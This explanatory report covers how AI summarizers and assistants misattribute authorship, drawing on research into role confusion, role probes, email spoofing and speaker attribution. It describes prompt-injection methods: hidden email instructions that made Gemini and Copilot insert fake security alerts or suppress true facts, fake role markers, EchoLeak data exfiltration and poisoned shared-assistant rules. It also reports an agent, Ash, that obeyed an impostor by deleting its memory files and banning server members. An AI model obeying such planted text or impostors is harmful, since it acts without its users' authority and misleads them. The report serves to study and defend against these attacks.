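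Timing probably matters too. In 1978, Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues ran the experiments this one is modelled on, with slides of an accident and 1,242 participants. Misleading information had a larger effect when people received it just before the memory test than right after the event. Bussewitz reports that AI notetakers can deliver a recap within seconds of a meeting ending. Loftus's result suggests that reading a mistaken recap then might do less harm than reading it two weeks later, just before deciding whose job something was.

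An earlier experiment used written articles, which are closer to meeting notes than a video is. In *Slip through the chat*, 180 participants read three articles, and some then read an AI summary or discussed the articles with a chatbot. Some of the summaries and chatbots included false information. People who talked to a misleading chatbot were 2.92 times as likely to form false memories as people who had only read the articles. Misleading summaries had a very different effect from conversation. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, only 5 of the 15 questions tested the false information, so each person had few chances to be misled. If the result carries over to meetings, getting a wrong answer from an assistant about what Tom promised could distort memory more than reading the same mistake in the notes.

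Companies that ask participants to approve the notes rely on memories that reading the notes may have changed. If Tom reads that Priya promised the fix and doesn't object the next day, his silence is weak evidence that the notes are right. The chat log or the recording is a better check because reading the summary doesn't alter it.

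## How does a language model work out who wrote a passage?

A language model has a reliable way to tell whether a passage came from the user, a tool or the model itself, because the software marks each change of role with tokens that only it can insert. Experiments published in 2026 show that models often rely on other cues, such as the style of a passage or typed text that resembles a marker. When those cues are misleading, the model attributes text to the wrong role, an error called role confusion.

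The software usually inserts no such tokens for named people. A model that receives a whole group chat inside one message has only the weaker cues, and there is little direct evidence on how it weighs a colleague's name against their writing style.

### The reliable method and two shortcuts

Suppose Dana asks an assistant to summarize the release thread, and the assistant fetches its five messages with a tool. The model's input contains Dana's request, marked as user text, and the thread, marked as a tool result. The thread ends with Tom's "Make it the 21st." To find that line's role, the model only has to look back to the last special token and read the role after it, which is "tool".

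This is easy for a neural network. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that even a two-layer network could do it. The method is also hard to fool, because if somebody types the characters of a special token into a message, the software turns them into several ordinary tokens, which the model receives instead of the real marker.

But a model can do nearly as well on ordinary conversations with either of two shortcuts. One is to judge by content and style, since short instructions mostly come from users and blocks of structured data mostly come from tools. A model using this shortcut could take the short instruction "Make it the 21st" for a request from Dana, the user, and change the date in her calendar.

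The other shortcut is to look for the nearest role name that seems to start a message, without checking that a real special token comes before it. A model using this shortcut would attribute Tom's line correctly unless somebody had typed an imitation marker into the thread.

Edelman and colleagues work out what each rule would do with four kinds of message:

| Rule | Ordinary message | Misleading content | Fake boundary | Both |
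|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Trust any apparent boundary | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Trust only special tokens | Right | Right | Right | Right |

All three rules give the same answers on ordinary conversations (first column), so training on such conversations doesn't favour the reliable rule, and a model can learn a shortcut instead. The rules give different answers only when a message contains something unusual, such as a tool result that reads like a request.

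### Looking for roles inside the model

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, looked for these cues in models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes for each token as it processes a text. They built "role probes", which estimate from those numbers what role the model assigns to a token. The procedure has four steps:

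1. Take 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long, that have nothing to do with conversations with an AI.
2. Make a copy of each passage for each of five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool), and put that role's tags around it.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the activations for the tokens of the passage, leaving out the tags themselves.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict from a token's activations which tags surrounded it.

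The classifier gives each role a score, a weighted sum of the activations, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If *h* is the list of activations for a token, and each role *r* has its own weights *w* and constant *b*, the probability of a role is:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) ÷ sum of exp(w_k · h + b_k) over all roles k

The design depends on the passages being identical. In real conversations, users ask questions and tools return data, so a classifier trained on such conversations could learn to recognize questions. Here only the tags differ between copies, so the probe has to learn how the tags change the activations.

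A probe could still have told the roles apart by their position in the input. Many models write private reasoning before the answer, inside the assistant's turn, so the answer always comes later in the input. Ye and colleagues added random filler text to even out the positions. They also accepted a probe only if it correctly identified roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

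#### Three versions of a conversation about tomatoes

The first tests used gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights. A user asks it how to grow tomatoes, and then whether a beginner in Austin, Texas, should grow them indoors or outdoors. The model writes some reasoning before each answer. Ye and colleagues ran the probe on this conversation with the correct tags, with no tags, and with a single pair of user tags around the whole text. The table shows the average probability that the probe gave to the role each passage originally had:

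| Original role | Correct tags | No tags | All tagged as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The scores must have come from the words, which were all that remained of the original roles. If the tags had determined the scores, the probabilities would have fallen to about chance without them, and the figures for the reasoning and the assistant's answers in the last column would have been near zero. Both figures hardly changed, and the probe gave the user role a probability of only 2% for the reasoning and 1% for the answers.

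Small features of style can make a large difference. The model's reasoning is clipped and often starts with "The user wants". When Ye and colleagues put imitations of such reasoning into user messages, the probe assigned an average probability of 79% that the text was reasoning. Replacing "The user" lowered this to 65%, and turning the clipped fragments into normal sentences lowered it to 42%. The researchers also used such imitations to attack models, and the attacks succeeded more often when the probe assigned a higher probability.

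The tomato conversation is a favourable case for the method. In a plain-language account of the work, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), the researchers note that gpt-oss-20b separates all the roles unusually clearly, while fewer models have a distinct internal signature for reasoning. For a broader test they took user messages from 200 real conversations, had each of four models write its own replies, and put everything inside tool tags. This is roughly what happens when an assistant fetches a thread in which people are asking for things. The figures below are for the users' messages:

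| Model | User probability, user tags | User probability, tool tags | Tool probability, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tags lowered the user probability by 3 to 12 percentage points, but the style of the messages had a much larger effect. The models' own replies kept an assistant probability of 85% to 98% inside the tool tags.

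#### Does a high score mean that the model is confused?

A model can recognize a text's style without mistaking its source. If Dana pasted an old chat with an assistant into an email, Tom could pick out the assistant's lines and still know that Dana had sent them. The probe gives only one set of probabilities per token, so its results don't rule out that the model also represents the real tags elsewhere in its activations.

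The link with behaviour is better evidence of confusion, because a model that tracked the real source should have ignored the imitations, however convincing their style. But Ye and colleagues probed only four models, with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and acknowledge that larger ones remain to be tested.

They also found cues other than style. Writing "User:" in front of a command made it register more strongly as user text, even though the label is just typed text. System instructions registered less as system text the further they were from the start of the input, and inserting more system tags along the way didn't help.

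### Asking models who sent a passage

Edelman and colleagues tested whether models can identify roles by asking them directly. In their "Who Said What" test, they give a model a finished conversation and pick a snippet of a few tokens that appears only once in it. They then add a user message asking the model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the message containing that snippet was a tool result. They take the word the model scores as more likely and check it against the message's real role.

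The test has two conditions, which separate the two shortcuts:

- In the misleading-content condition, the researchers take several consecutive messages from a real conversation between a user, an assistant and its tools, and put their text into a single message. The question is about a passage from the middle, whose original role differs from the role of the message it is now in. A model that judges by content will give the original role.
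- In the fake-structure condition, they fill the messages with random web text, so that the content holds no clue to the role. They then surround some of the text with imitation special tokens and role names. They try several styles of imitation on each model and report the most effective one, so the results describe something close to the worst case.

Fake structure caused errors in Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content rarely did. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was wrong more often with misleading content than with fake structure. Edelman and colleagues plot the rates for these models in a chart but don't give exact percentages in the text.

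They do give figures for Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized Chinese model with downloadable weights, in a version of the test based on their own set of tool-use tasks:

| Conversation | Correct answers, Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% |
| Fake markers in Qwen's own format | 0% |
| Fake markers in other formats | 0% |

Guessing would be right about half the time on a yes-or-no question, so a score of 0% means Qwen followed the wrong cue every time. An ordinary test on unaltered conversations reveals little, because Qwen could have got its perfect score there using either shortcut.

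The Gemini result limits how far the findings of Ye and colleagues apply. Style outweighed tags in the four models they tested, but misleading content hardly ever fools Gemini, so it can't be relying mainly on style. It isn't using the reliable method consistently either, because the fake markers did fool it.

The comparison between models is less certain than the failures. Edelman and colleagues warn that the results appear to depend on the exact wording of the question, and that a model may use different cues in different contexts.

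The question in the misleading-content condition can also be misunderstood. It is about the message that contains the snippet, but a model might answer according to who first wrote the words. For security, the message containing the words is what matters, because an assistant shouldn't obey a web page that quotes a user. For a summary of forwarded email, both matter. If Dana forwards a note from Tom, the summary should credit the note to Tom and may also need to mention that Dana forwarded it. This ambiguity can't explain the failures with fake structure, where the text was random and had no earlier role in the conversation.

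#### Single words, with almost no style

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) uses a test borrowed from research on human memory. The test gives a model few stylistic clues about who produced a word. In some trials, the user supplied a pair of words and the model repeated the second. In others, the user supplied only the first word and the model made up the second. The model then had to identify whether the second word had come from the user or from itself.

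When the question came right after the pair, the six models recognized all their own words. When it came after a whole block of pairs, they did much worse. Without feedback on their answers, they correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own. Their average accuracy, 57%, was not far above chance, so they were mostly crediting words to the user regardless of the source. One version of Gemma 3, a Google model, attributed all its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs. Feedback removed this bias, but accuracy was still only about 57% for both kinds of word.

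The error runs in a similar direction to the one in the Claude Code reports, where Claude credited its own invented approvals to the user. This is weak evidence about Claude, because the six models tested were old open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families. The task was also harder than it sounds, because the model had repeated the user's words. Every second word therefore appeared in the model's own output, and it had to work out whether the user had written that word first.

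### Position, role and label

A role tag normally comes with a particular place in the input and often with a descriptive label. A system prompt, for example, comes first and may begin with "Operator policy". In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied the tag, position and label separately while keeping the wording of the instructions the same. They gave 14 models conflicting one-line instructions, such as different ways of capitalizing the names in a data file, and recorded which one each model followed. They tested the models with thinking on and off where possible, for a total of 26 configurations, and collected almost 1.9 million replies.

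Order had a large effect when two conflicting lines shared a message. Of the replies that followed either line, 72% to 95% followed the first. That share was only 23% to 63% when the same lines came in separate messages.

Across messages, the results depended on the family of models. "Operator" below means an instruction in the system message, or in gpt-oss's equivalent, the developer message:

| Family | Later of two instructions wins (user, tool or saved note) | Operator's instruction, sent first, beats a later one |
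|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% |

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system and developer messages above user messages. This may explain its last figure, although the model families also differ in other ways.

Laddha and colleagues separated the role from the label by sending the operator's line either in its real role or as user text with the same label. On tasks about output format, gpt-oss followed the line 11 to 14 percentage points more often when it came in the real role. Real tags can therefore affect behaviour even when the wording and position stay the same. This fits the results from the role probes, which could learn to recognize tags from neutral text only because tags leave some trace there. Tags seem to matter more when the style of the text doesn't point to another role.

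On tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the real role had the opposite effect. Every configuration followed the operator's line less often, by 6 to 49 points, when it was in the real system message than when it appeared as labelled user text. Laddha and colleagues caution that these models' formats also put descriptions of the available tools in the system message. Changing the line's role therefore also changed its position relative to those descriptions, and either change could have caused the drop.

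These results concern which instruction a model follows, and a model can follow one person's instruction while correctly reporting what another said. If the preference for the first line in a message carried over to reading, it would be a serious problem for summaries, because a chat thread usually arrives in one message with the latest decision at the end. But Gemini 3 Flash chose the current rule every time in the EverMemBench test, even with a year of chat in the input, so the preference evidently doesn't have to carry over.

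### From roles to people

If the example thread reaches the model as one tool result, the reliable method shows only that all five messages came from a tool. It can't separate Priya from Tom, because no special token marks where Priya's words end and Tom's begin. The model has to use the names written in the text, so it depends on the second shortcut, trusting whatever looks like a boundary. That works well as long as the software wrote the names and nobody has typed a false one.

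#### How a model connects a name with a statement

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models connect names with facts inside a single text. Their examples are lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about one of the people. They found three mechanisms that can lead to the answer:

- A positional mechanism works out that Tim is in the fourth clause and retrieves the item from the fourth clause.
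- A lexical mechanism looks for the clause that contains "Tim" and retrieves the item there.
- A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, "tea", which the model has set up earlier in its processing.

Normally all three mechanisms lead to "tea". To tell them apart, the researchers ran the model on a second list, in which Ann came second and loved pie, and asked about Ann. They then copied the activations from just before the answer into the run on the first list. If the model now answered "jam", it had used position, because Joe's jam is second in the first list. An answer of "ale" pointed to the lexical mechanism, because Ann loves ale in the first list, and "pie" pointed to the reflexive one.

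In lists of 20 clauses, position largely determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the model examined most closely. Many other answers came from clauses close to the right position, as if the model represented position only roughly. The general pattern held for nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

A model that relied on such a rough sense of position in a long chat could credit a statement to whoever wrote the message before or after it. The experiments don't show how often this happens, because the researchers forced the mechanisms to disagree. In normal use, the other two mechanisms can make up for a vague position. The lists were also simpler than a chat, because each item occurred only once. In the example thread, "the 14th" occurs in three messages by two people, so finding the date isn't enough to find who proposed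 it.

#### Does a colleague's style compete with the name?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't vary anybody's style. Style could mislead a model about Priya and Tom only if text contains clues to who wrote it. Text does contain such clues, though a single line usually has few. *Speaker Fuzzy Fingerprints* (2025) describes a system that identifies characters in the television series *Friends* from their lines. It was right 27% of the time when given one line alone and over 70% when also given the five preceding turns. Much of the useful information therefore comes from the surrounding conversation, such as who has just asked a question, and less from how a character talks.

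Large language models can use such clues too. In *Voices as Handles* (2026), GPT-5.6-terra estimated the number of participants in 120 dialogues from transcripts without speaker labels. It was exactly right for about 34% and within one for 72%. The result suggests that the words alone reveal something about who is speaking, although counting speakers is easier than identifying them and the transcripts still showed where each turn began.

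Neither study shows what happens when the clues contradict a name. Three others come closer, each from a different direction.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that wording people associate with women or men influenced how models responded to their users more than explicit signs of gender, such as a name. The models weren't identifying who wrote a message, so this shows only that style can outweigh a name in another task.

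*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) shows that a model's expectations about people can override the text. In one example, a CEO talks to a writer about how "she" wants a story to be written. A model with 14 billion parameters took "she" to be the CEO in all ten attempts. In the paper's examples of sentences like this, adding typical learners' mistakes made the model choose the person who fitted the gender stereotype in most attempts. Office chats are full of typing errors and pronouns, so a summarizer could plausibly make the same mistake when it replaces "she" with a name. However, the model's mistakes were about whom a pronoun refers to, and a speaker label identifies a person much more clearly than a pronoun does.

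The third study, *Reducing Sensitivity on Speaker Names for Text Generation from Dialogues* (2023), found that replacing only the speakers' names in a dialogue could change more of a model's summary than just those names. The effect was larger for people who spoke early or often. Names thus affected how these older models processed the conversation, when they should only have identified the speakers. The study measured how much the summaries changed, not whether they credited more statements to the wrong person.

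Style probably also matters less between colleagues than between roles. During training, a model processes a huge number of user messages and tool results, so it has strong expectations about how each one reads. It has no such expectations about Priya, and could form them only from her earlier messages, notes in its memory, or assumptions based on her name or job. In a five-message thread, it therefore has very few expectations that could conflict with the label, though a channel with months of messages could give it stronger ones.

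A direct test could adapt the misleading-content condition of "Who Said What". Researchers would take a long chat in which Priya writes short, informal messages and Tom writes long, careful ones, then put Tom's name on one of Priya's later messages. They would ask the model who sent it and compare the answers with those for the unaltered chat. Swapping the names throughout wouldn't work, because Tom's name would then go with the informal style in every message. The relabelled message would also have to contain nothing that only Priya could have written. None of the studies described here ran this test.

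Even a clear result would have different consequences for chats and meetings. Chat software records who sent each message, so a model that credited a message to someone else because of its style would introduce an error. In a meeting transcript, diarization may have put Priya's words under Tom's name, and a model that favored style over the label could sometimes correct the mistake.

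## How can someone get their words credited to another person?

A sender can get words credited to someone else without breaking into that person's account. Anyone can choose the name that appears beside their email address or make up a quotation. Hidden text can make a model treat a stranger's email as a request from its user. When a group shares an assistant, one member's ordinary messages can change what it does for the others. Email authentication doesn't prevent any of this, because it verifies the domain a message came from, not the person named in it.

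Crediting the wrong person can do more harm when the assistant can act as well as summarize. Suppose an outsider writes to Priya under Tom's name that the release has moved to the 28th. If Priya's assistant only reports that Tom moved the release, she is misled about who sent the message but can still ask Tom. If the assistant also changes the release calendar, it makes a change the outsider had no authority to request, perhaps before Priya has read anything.

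### What email authentication verifies

An email carries several details about its sender. The display name, such as "Tom", is free text, and the From address usually stands beside it. Mail servers also use an envelope address, which readers rarely see, to return mail they can't deliver. Three standards check the domains in these addresses, meaning the part after the @:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from a server on the list for the envelope address.
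- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature covering the body and some of the headers. A valid signature shows which domain signed the message and that the signed parts haven't changed since.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to the address that readers see. A message passes if the domain in its From address matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner can ask other servers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

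| Detail | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|
| Domain in the From address | The domain authorized the message |
| Name before the @ | Nothing, unless the domain controls which addresses its users can send from |
| Display name | Nothing about whose name it is |
| Company that the domain seems to belong to | Nothing, since a lookalike domain can also pass |
| Text quoted or forwarded in the body | At most that nobody has changed it since the domain signed the message |

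An outsider who owns a domain can therefore pass all three checks while using Tom's name. A genuine email from Dana that contains an invented quotation from Tom also passes, because Dana's company did send it.

A message from a trusted company can contain a stranger's words. Cofense, an email security company, describes fraudsters who open an account with a legitimate service and type their text into a field such as the name of a meeting. The service then includes that text in an invitation sent from its own domain. A summary that credited the text to the service would be wrong about who wrote it, even though the service did send it.

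A failed check doesn't prove forgery either. When a server forwards mail automatically, SPF often fails because the forwarding server isn't on the original domain's list.

#### What the model receives

A language model can't run these checks from the text of an email, because they require records that domain owners publish online, and SPF also depends on which server delivered the message. The receiving server runs the checks and usually adds the results to the headers, but a model can use them only if the software passes them to it.

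Public descriptions suggest that the model often doesn't receive an email's authentication results. In *Your AI Just Got Catphished*, Sadek and Kuznetsov (2025) report that connectors, which link an assistant to a mailbox or another application, give the model the same header lines that a human reader sees. Their example includes a message ID, the date, the sender's display name and address, and the recipient, but no authentication results. The security blog Insinuator (2025) extracted the context that one email assistant gave its model. That context included the date and time, the user's account, saved memories about the user and some information about any open email thread.

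Products differ, so two examples can't show what all of them do. But a model with only these details would have to judge a sender by name and address alone.

### A borrowed name in an email

In research published in December 2025 by ActiveFence, a security company now called Alice, Sadek and Kuznetsov sent emails from an unrelated address with a display name that looked like a chief executive's name and company address. When the assistants summarized the emails, they identified the sender by the display name and ignored the real domain.

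ActiveFence reports the same result across several models and connectors. It says a model noticed the address inside the display name in a few cases, but that adding an instruction to ignore the headers overcame this. It doesn't list the models or give the number of attempts, so its post provides no success rate. ActiveFence has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells protection for AI systems and recommends that companies put a control layer between users and models.

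The basic error is still easy to believe because summaries normally refer to people by name, and "Tom asked for the invoice" reads better than a sentence with an email address in it. A reader of the summary may never see the address. They could check it in the original message, though some mail apps show only the display name until the reader taps it. Sadek and Kuznetsov didn't test how many people would notice the false sender in the original.

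They also describe a hypothetical case in which a finance manager's assistant builds a task list from the chief executive's emails. A false request to change an account's payment details could then become a task, which another agent might carry out. The case shows how a wrong name in a summary can give a request false authority at the next step. The agent that makes the change might receive only the task, not the email behind it.

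### A borrowed name in a chat

Chat platforms give each account a number that stays the same when the display name changes. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which an AI agent used this number to recognize an impostor in one channel, then accepted the same impostor in another.

Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat platform Discord and control of their own virtual machines. One agent, Ash, ran on Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another participant repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the person to Chris.

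The participant then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account number hadn't changed and refused again.

The participant, still using the name "Chris", next opened a private channel with Ash, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. Ash accepted the participant as its owner, mainly because of the name and the tone of the messages, and began preparing to shut down the system. The participant also got Ash to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of past conversations, then to change its name and reassign administrative access.

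The impostor's account number was the same in both channels. In the first, Ash could compare it with the number on the earlier messages, but the new channel had no earlier messages. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's account number in the agent's standing instructions, though they consider this only a partial fix because other platforms may not offer an identifier as reliable.

This was one incident with one agent, so it can't show how often such impersonation succeeds. The main harm came from the agent's actions, not from a misleading summary. But if Chris had later asked for a summary of the private channel, an assistant relying on display names would have reported that Chris ordered the deletion.

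### Quotations that nobody wrote

If Dana's email quotes a paragraph under the line "On Tuesday Tom wrote", a summarizer will probably credit the paragraph to Tom. But the email shows only that Dana included it. Dana could have copied Tom's words faithfully, changed them or made them up.

The security company Forcepoint tested a false message of this kind in September 2026, in work led by Ben Gibney (Ahmed, 2026, *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*). The real part of the email concerned a supplier review on 24 August and an unpaid invoice for €8,650. Below it, the researchers added what looked like a second email, with its own sender, recipient, date and subject. This one gave the review date as 3 September and the invoice amount as €46,200.

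*AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026), a Japanese account, describes an experiment with six versions of an email containing a false message. The message was in plain view, below 30 blank lines or hidden, and each arrangement was tested with and without an explicit instruction to the AI. A summarizer processed each version ten times, and all 60 summaries contained the false amount and date.

The 60 out of 60 is nearer to six independent results than to 60, because the researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to zero. Ten runs on the same email were therefore close to repetitions.

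When the false message was in plain view, a careful summary would also have mentioned the €46,200, but explained that the figure came from a message included in the email and conflicted with the €8,650 above it. The published counts show that the false details appeared, but not whom the summaries credited with them.

The omissions are stronger evidence of failure. In the three versions with an explicit instruction, the summaries left out all four correct facts that the researchers looked for. Even without an instruction, the 30 blank lines were enough to make the summaries omit half of the correct information. A reader of such a summary might see no sign that the email contained two conflicting accounts.

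Forcepoint built the summarizer without the usual safeguards and tried only one mail client, so commercial products may do better. But a filter that looks for hidden text or commands would miss the version that used visible text and no instruction. To catch it, a system would have to check whether the second email had ever existed.

#### Invented threads in real fraud

Fraudsters already use invented conversations to deceive people. In one invoice scam described by the email security company Sublime Security, the fraudsters wrote two messages. The first announced an invoice and appeared to come from an executive of the software company ServiceNow, using an address with a domain resembling ServiceNow's. The second appeared to come from an employee of the target company and confirmed that the invoice was expected.

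An email can contain an invoice confirmation under your colleague's name that the colleague never gave. A summary reporting that "your colleague confirmed the invoice" would match the email's text but be false. A more cautious summary would report that the email contains a confirmation under the colleague's name. The recipient could then look for the original in the company's mail records or ask the colleague.

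The caution matters most when the false quotation is attributed to someone the reader trusts. A stranger's request for money, which may otherwise look suspicious, seems routine once a colleague has apparently approved it. If a summary reduces the thread to "ServiceNow sent the agreed invoice", it leaves out the colleague's name, so the reader doesn't know whom to ask about the approval.

### Text that passes for the user's request

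An email can also contain text meant for the assistant rather than the recipient. This is a form of prompt injection, which means putting text where a model will read it to change what the model does. If the model mistakes the text for its user's request, which can happen when the text is written like one, the sender gains the user's authority.

#### Gemini and a warning from Google

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 2025) describes a flaw that a researcher reported to 0DIN, Mozilla's reward programme for finding security flaws in AI. When the recipient of an email asked Gemini, Google's assistant, to summarize it, Gemini followed instructions hidden in the email and added a security warning that looked as if Google had written it. In the example reported by TechBriefly (2025), the warning claimed that the recipient's Gmail password was compromised and gave a phone number for support.

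The false BBC headline on iPhones also appeared under a trusted organization's name, but the software made that error unprompted. In the Gemini case, a stranger chose the words and Gemini presented them as Google's. The hidden instructions weren't visible in the email, so a recipient who opened it would have seen that it didn't contain the warning, but not where the warning had come from.

Google responded that it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of attackers using the method. It describes one defence that replaces unsafe links in Gemini's summaries of email threads with a note that they have been removed. That would help against a false link, but not against a false phone number. A Google help page still describes malicious content in shared material as a threat to Gemini users. Google's defences therefore reduce the risk, but some versions of the 2025 attack may still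 work.

#### Copilot and its fixes

The security company Permiso showed that hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot include believable security alerts in its summaries. It tested Outlook's "Summarize" button, the Copilot chat pane in Outlook and Copilot in Teams. The three behaved slightly differently, as TechRepublic's *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* also reports, so a company that tests an email in one can't assume the same result in another.

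Microsoft has issued a fix for a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-26133, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) lists as published in March 2026. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) links the flaw to hidden instructions in emails and files that manipulate Copilot's summaries. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) rates its severity at 7.1 out of 10 and lists an official fix and no known exploitation.

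Similar flaws kept appearing. A May entry from STAR Labs covers one in Outlook for iOS, and its *Outlook Copilot* (2026) covers another from July. Either flaw could let an attacker tamper with data. Both have official fixes, and STAR Labs lists no exploitation of either. The short entries don't establish whether the flaws could change a summary or a speaker's name.

#### What hidden text removed

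Most reports of manipulated summaries describe what the attacker added. A test that Forcepoint published in August 2026, a month before its work on false threads, also counted what disappeared. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, used two emails that looked almost identical in Outlook, one of which contained hidden text. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, summarized each of them ten times:

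| Detail in the summary | Ordinary email | Email with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| False amount of €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date of 3 September | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The name Diego Siciliani | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Deadline of 21 August | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The recipient could see only 537 of the 1,009 characters the model received. The hidden text included an instruction not to mention it, and none of the summaries did.

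The manipulated summary gave a false amount and left out Diego Siciliani's name. The omission is an attribution problem too, because a reader who knew he was involved could have asked him about the invoice, and he might have corrected the amount.

Gibney designed the summarizer to be as vulnerable as possible. It joined the email's headers and body into one string, and its system prompt contained only an instruction to summarize the email. The test used one message and one model, again at a temperature of zero. It shows what can happen in an unprotected system but doesn't measure how often it happens in Outlook or in products built on Claude.

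The two Forcepoint tests suggest that false content and explicit instructions have different effects. In September, the false amount appeared even without an instruction, so the model could repeat the text without mistaking it for the user's request. The instructions seem to have mattered more for suppressing the true facts. Preventing role confusion might therefore preserve the correct amount in the summary, but the false one could still appear.

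#### From demonstrations to real attacks

By October 2026, attackers were trying these methods outside laboratories. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

Sublime Security saw an email campaign on 22 October that combined several kinds of false credit, according to *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026). The emails, typically sent to a company's financial controller, demanded about $88,000 for an invoice. They used the names of the company's founders or chief executives and included invented reply chains, along with hidden instructions for assistants that summarize email or act on it.

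Such a combination gives the fraud more than one way to succeed. The controller might spot the false address but trust the summary, or an assistant might ignore the hidden instructions but still accept the display name. These reports show that attackers have sent such emails, but not that an assistant followed the instructions in them.

#### When the assistant acts

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows that hidden text can do harm even when a summary contains no false statement. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025. As Fortune (2025) describes the attack, someone sends an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions. Copilot reads the email in the background, follows the instructions and retrieves sensitive data from internal files. It then conceals where the instructions came from, so the user can't trace what happened. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

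The user in this case never asked for the data and didn't need to open the email. A correct summary wouldn't have prevented the harm, because Copilot had acted on a stranger's text. Concealing the source also made the mistake harder to correct.

Hidden text can also have a delayed effect. Microsoft warns that instructions in emails, documents and web pages can change an assistant's stored memory. Suppose an email causes Priya's assistant to save "Priya prefers the 28th". Weeks later, the assistant could report this as Priya's own preference, even if she has deleted the email.

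### One member's rule for everyone

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *MURMUR*, tested assistants shared by several users. An attacker with ordinary access presented a harmful instruction as a general rule. The assistant applied it when working for someone else in 69% of tests with GPT-4.1 and 85% with Claude Sonnet 4, both now old models. Standard prompt injections in material fetched by tools worked on the same models in at most 2% of tests. Patlan and colleagues suggest that models distinguish users from assistants but don't reliably distinguish one user from another.

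Someone can get their words credited to a whole team without using a false name. If one member tells a shared assistant that all release dates need their approval, the assistant may later enforce that rule on another member as if the whole team had agreed to it. This can also happen without any bad intent, because an assistant can mistakenly apply one person's preference to everyone.

Another incident in *Agents of Chaos* shows how such a rule can change after an agent has accepted it. A participant who wasn't Ash's owner persuaded it to help write a constitution for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the participant could still edit the text. They later added a list of banned members and asked Ash to enforce it. Ash removed people from the server, including some of the researchers.

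Ash could have used an account number to identify who was asking for the bans. It would still have needed to know whether that person had the right to order them, and whether the document was the same one Ash had agreed to.

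## How can attribution be measured?

To measure attribution, a tester has to split a summary into separate claims and check who made each one, because a wrong name barely changes the score for a whole summary. Language models can do some of this checking, but on naturally occurring errors the best of four models had a balanced accuracy of only about 73%, and at that level most of its warnings could be false alarms. Newer models have found nearly all the speaker swaps that researchers planted, but these are probably easier to spot than natural errors.

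### The trouble with counting shared words

Against the reference "Tom will have the fix ready by Friday", ROUGE would prefer a false sentence to a correct one, as in the example of Mohit and Darlene:

| Model's sentence | Correct? | ROUGE-1 (single words) | ROUGE-2 (pairs of words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Priya will have the fix ready by Friday" | No | 0.875 | 0.86 |
| "By Friday the fix will be done, Tom promised" | Yes | 0.71 | 0.27 |

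The false sentence shares seven of its eight words with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 7/8, or 0.88. The correct sentence has nine words and shares six, so it scores 2 × 6 ÷ (9 + 8), or 0.71. A wrong name lowers the score no more than a wrong "the" does, and in a longer summary it would lower the score even less.

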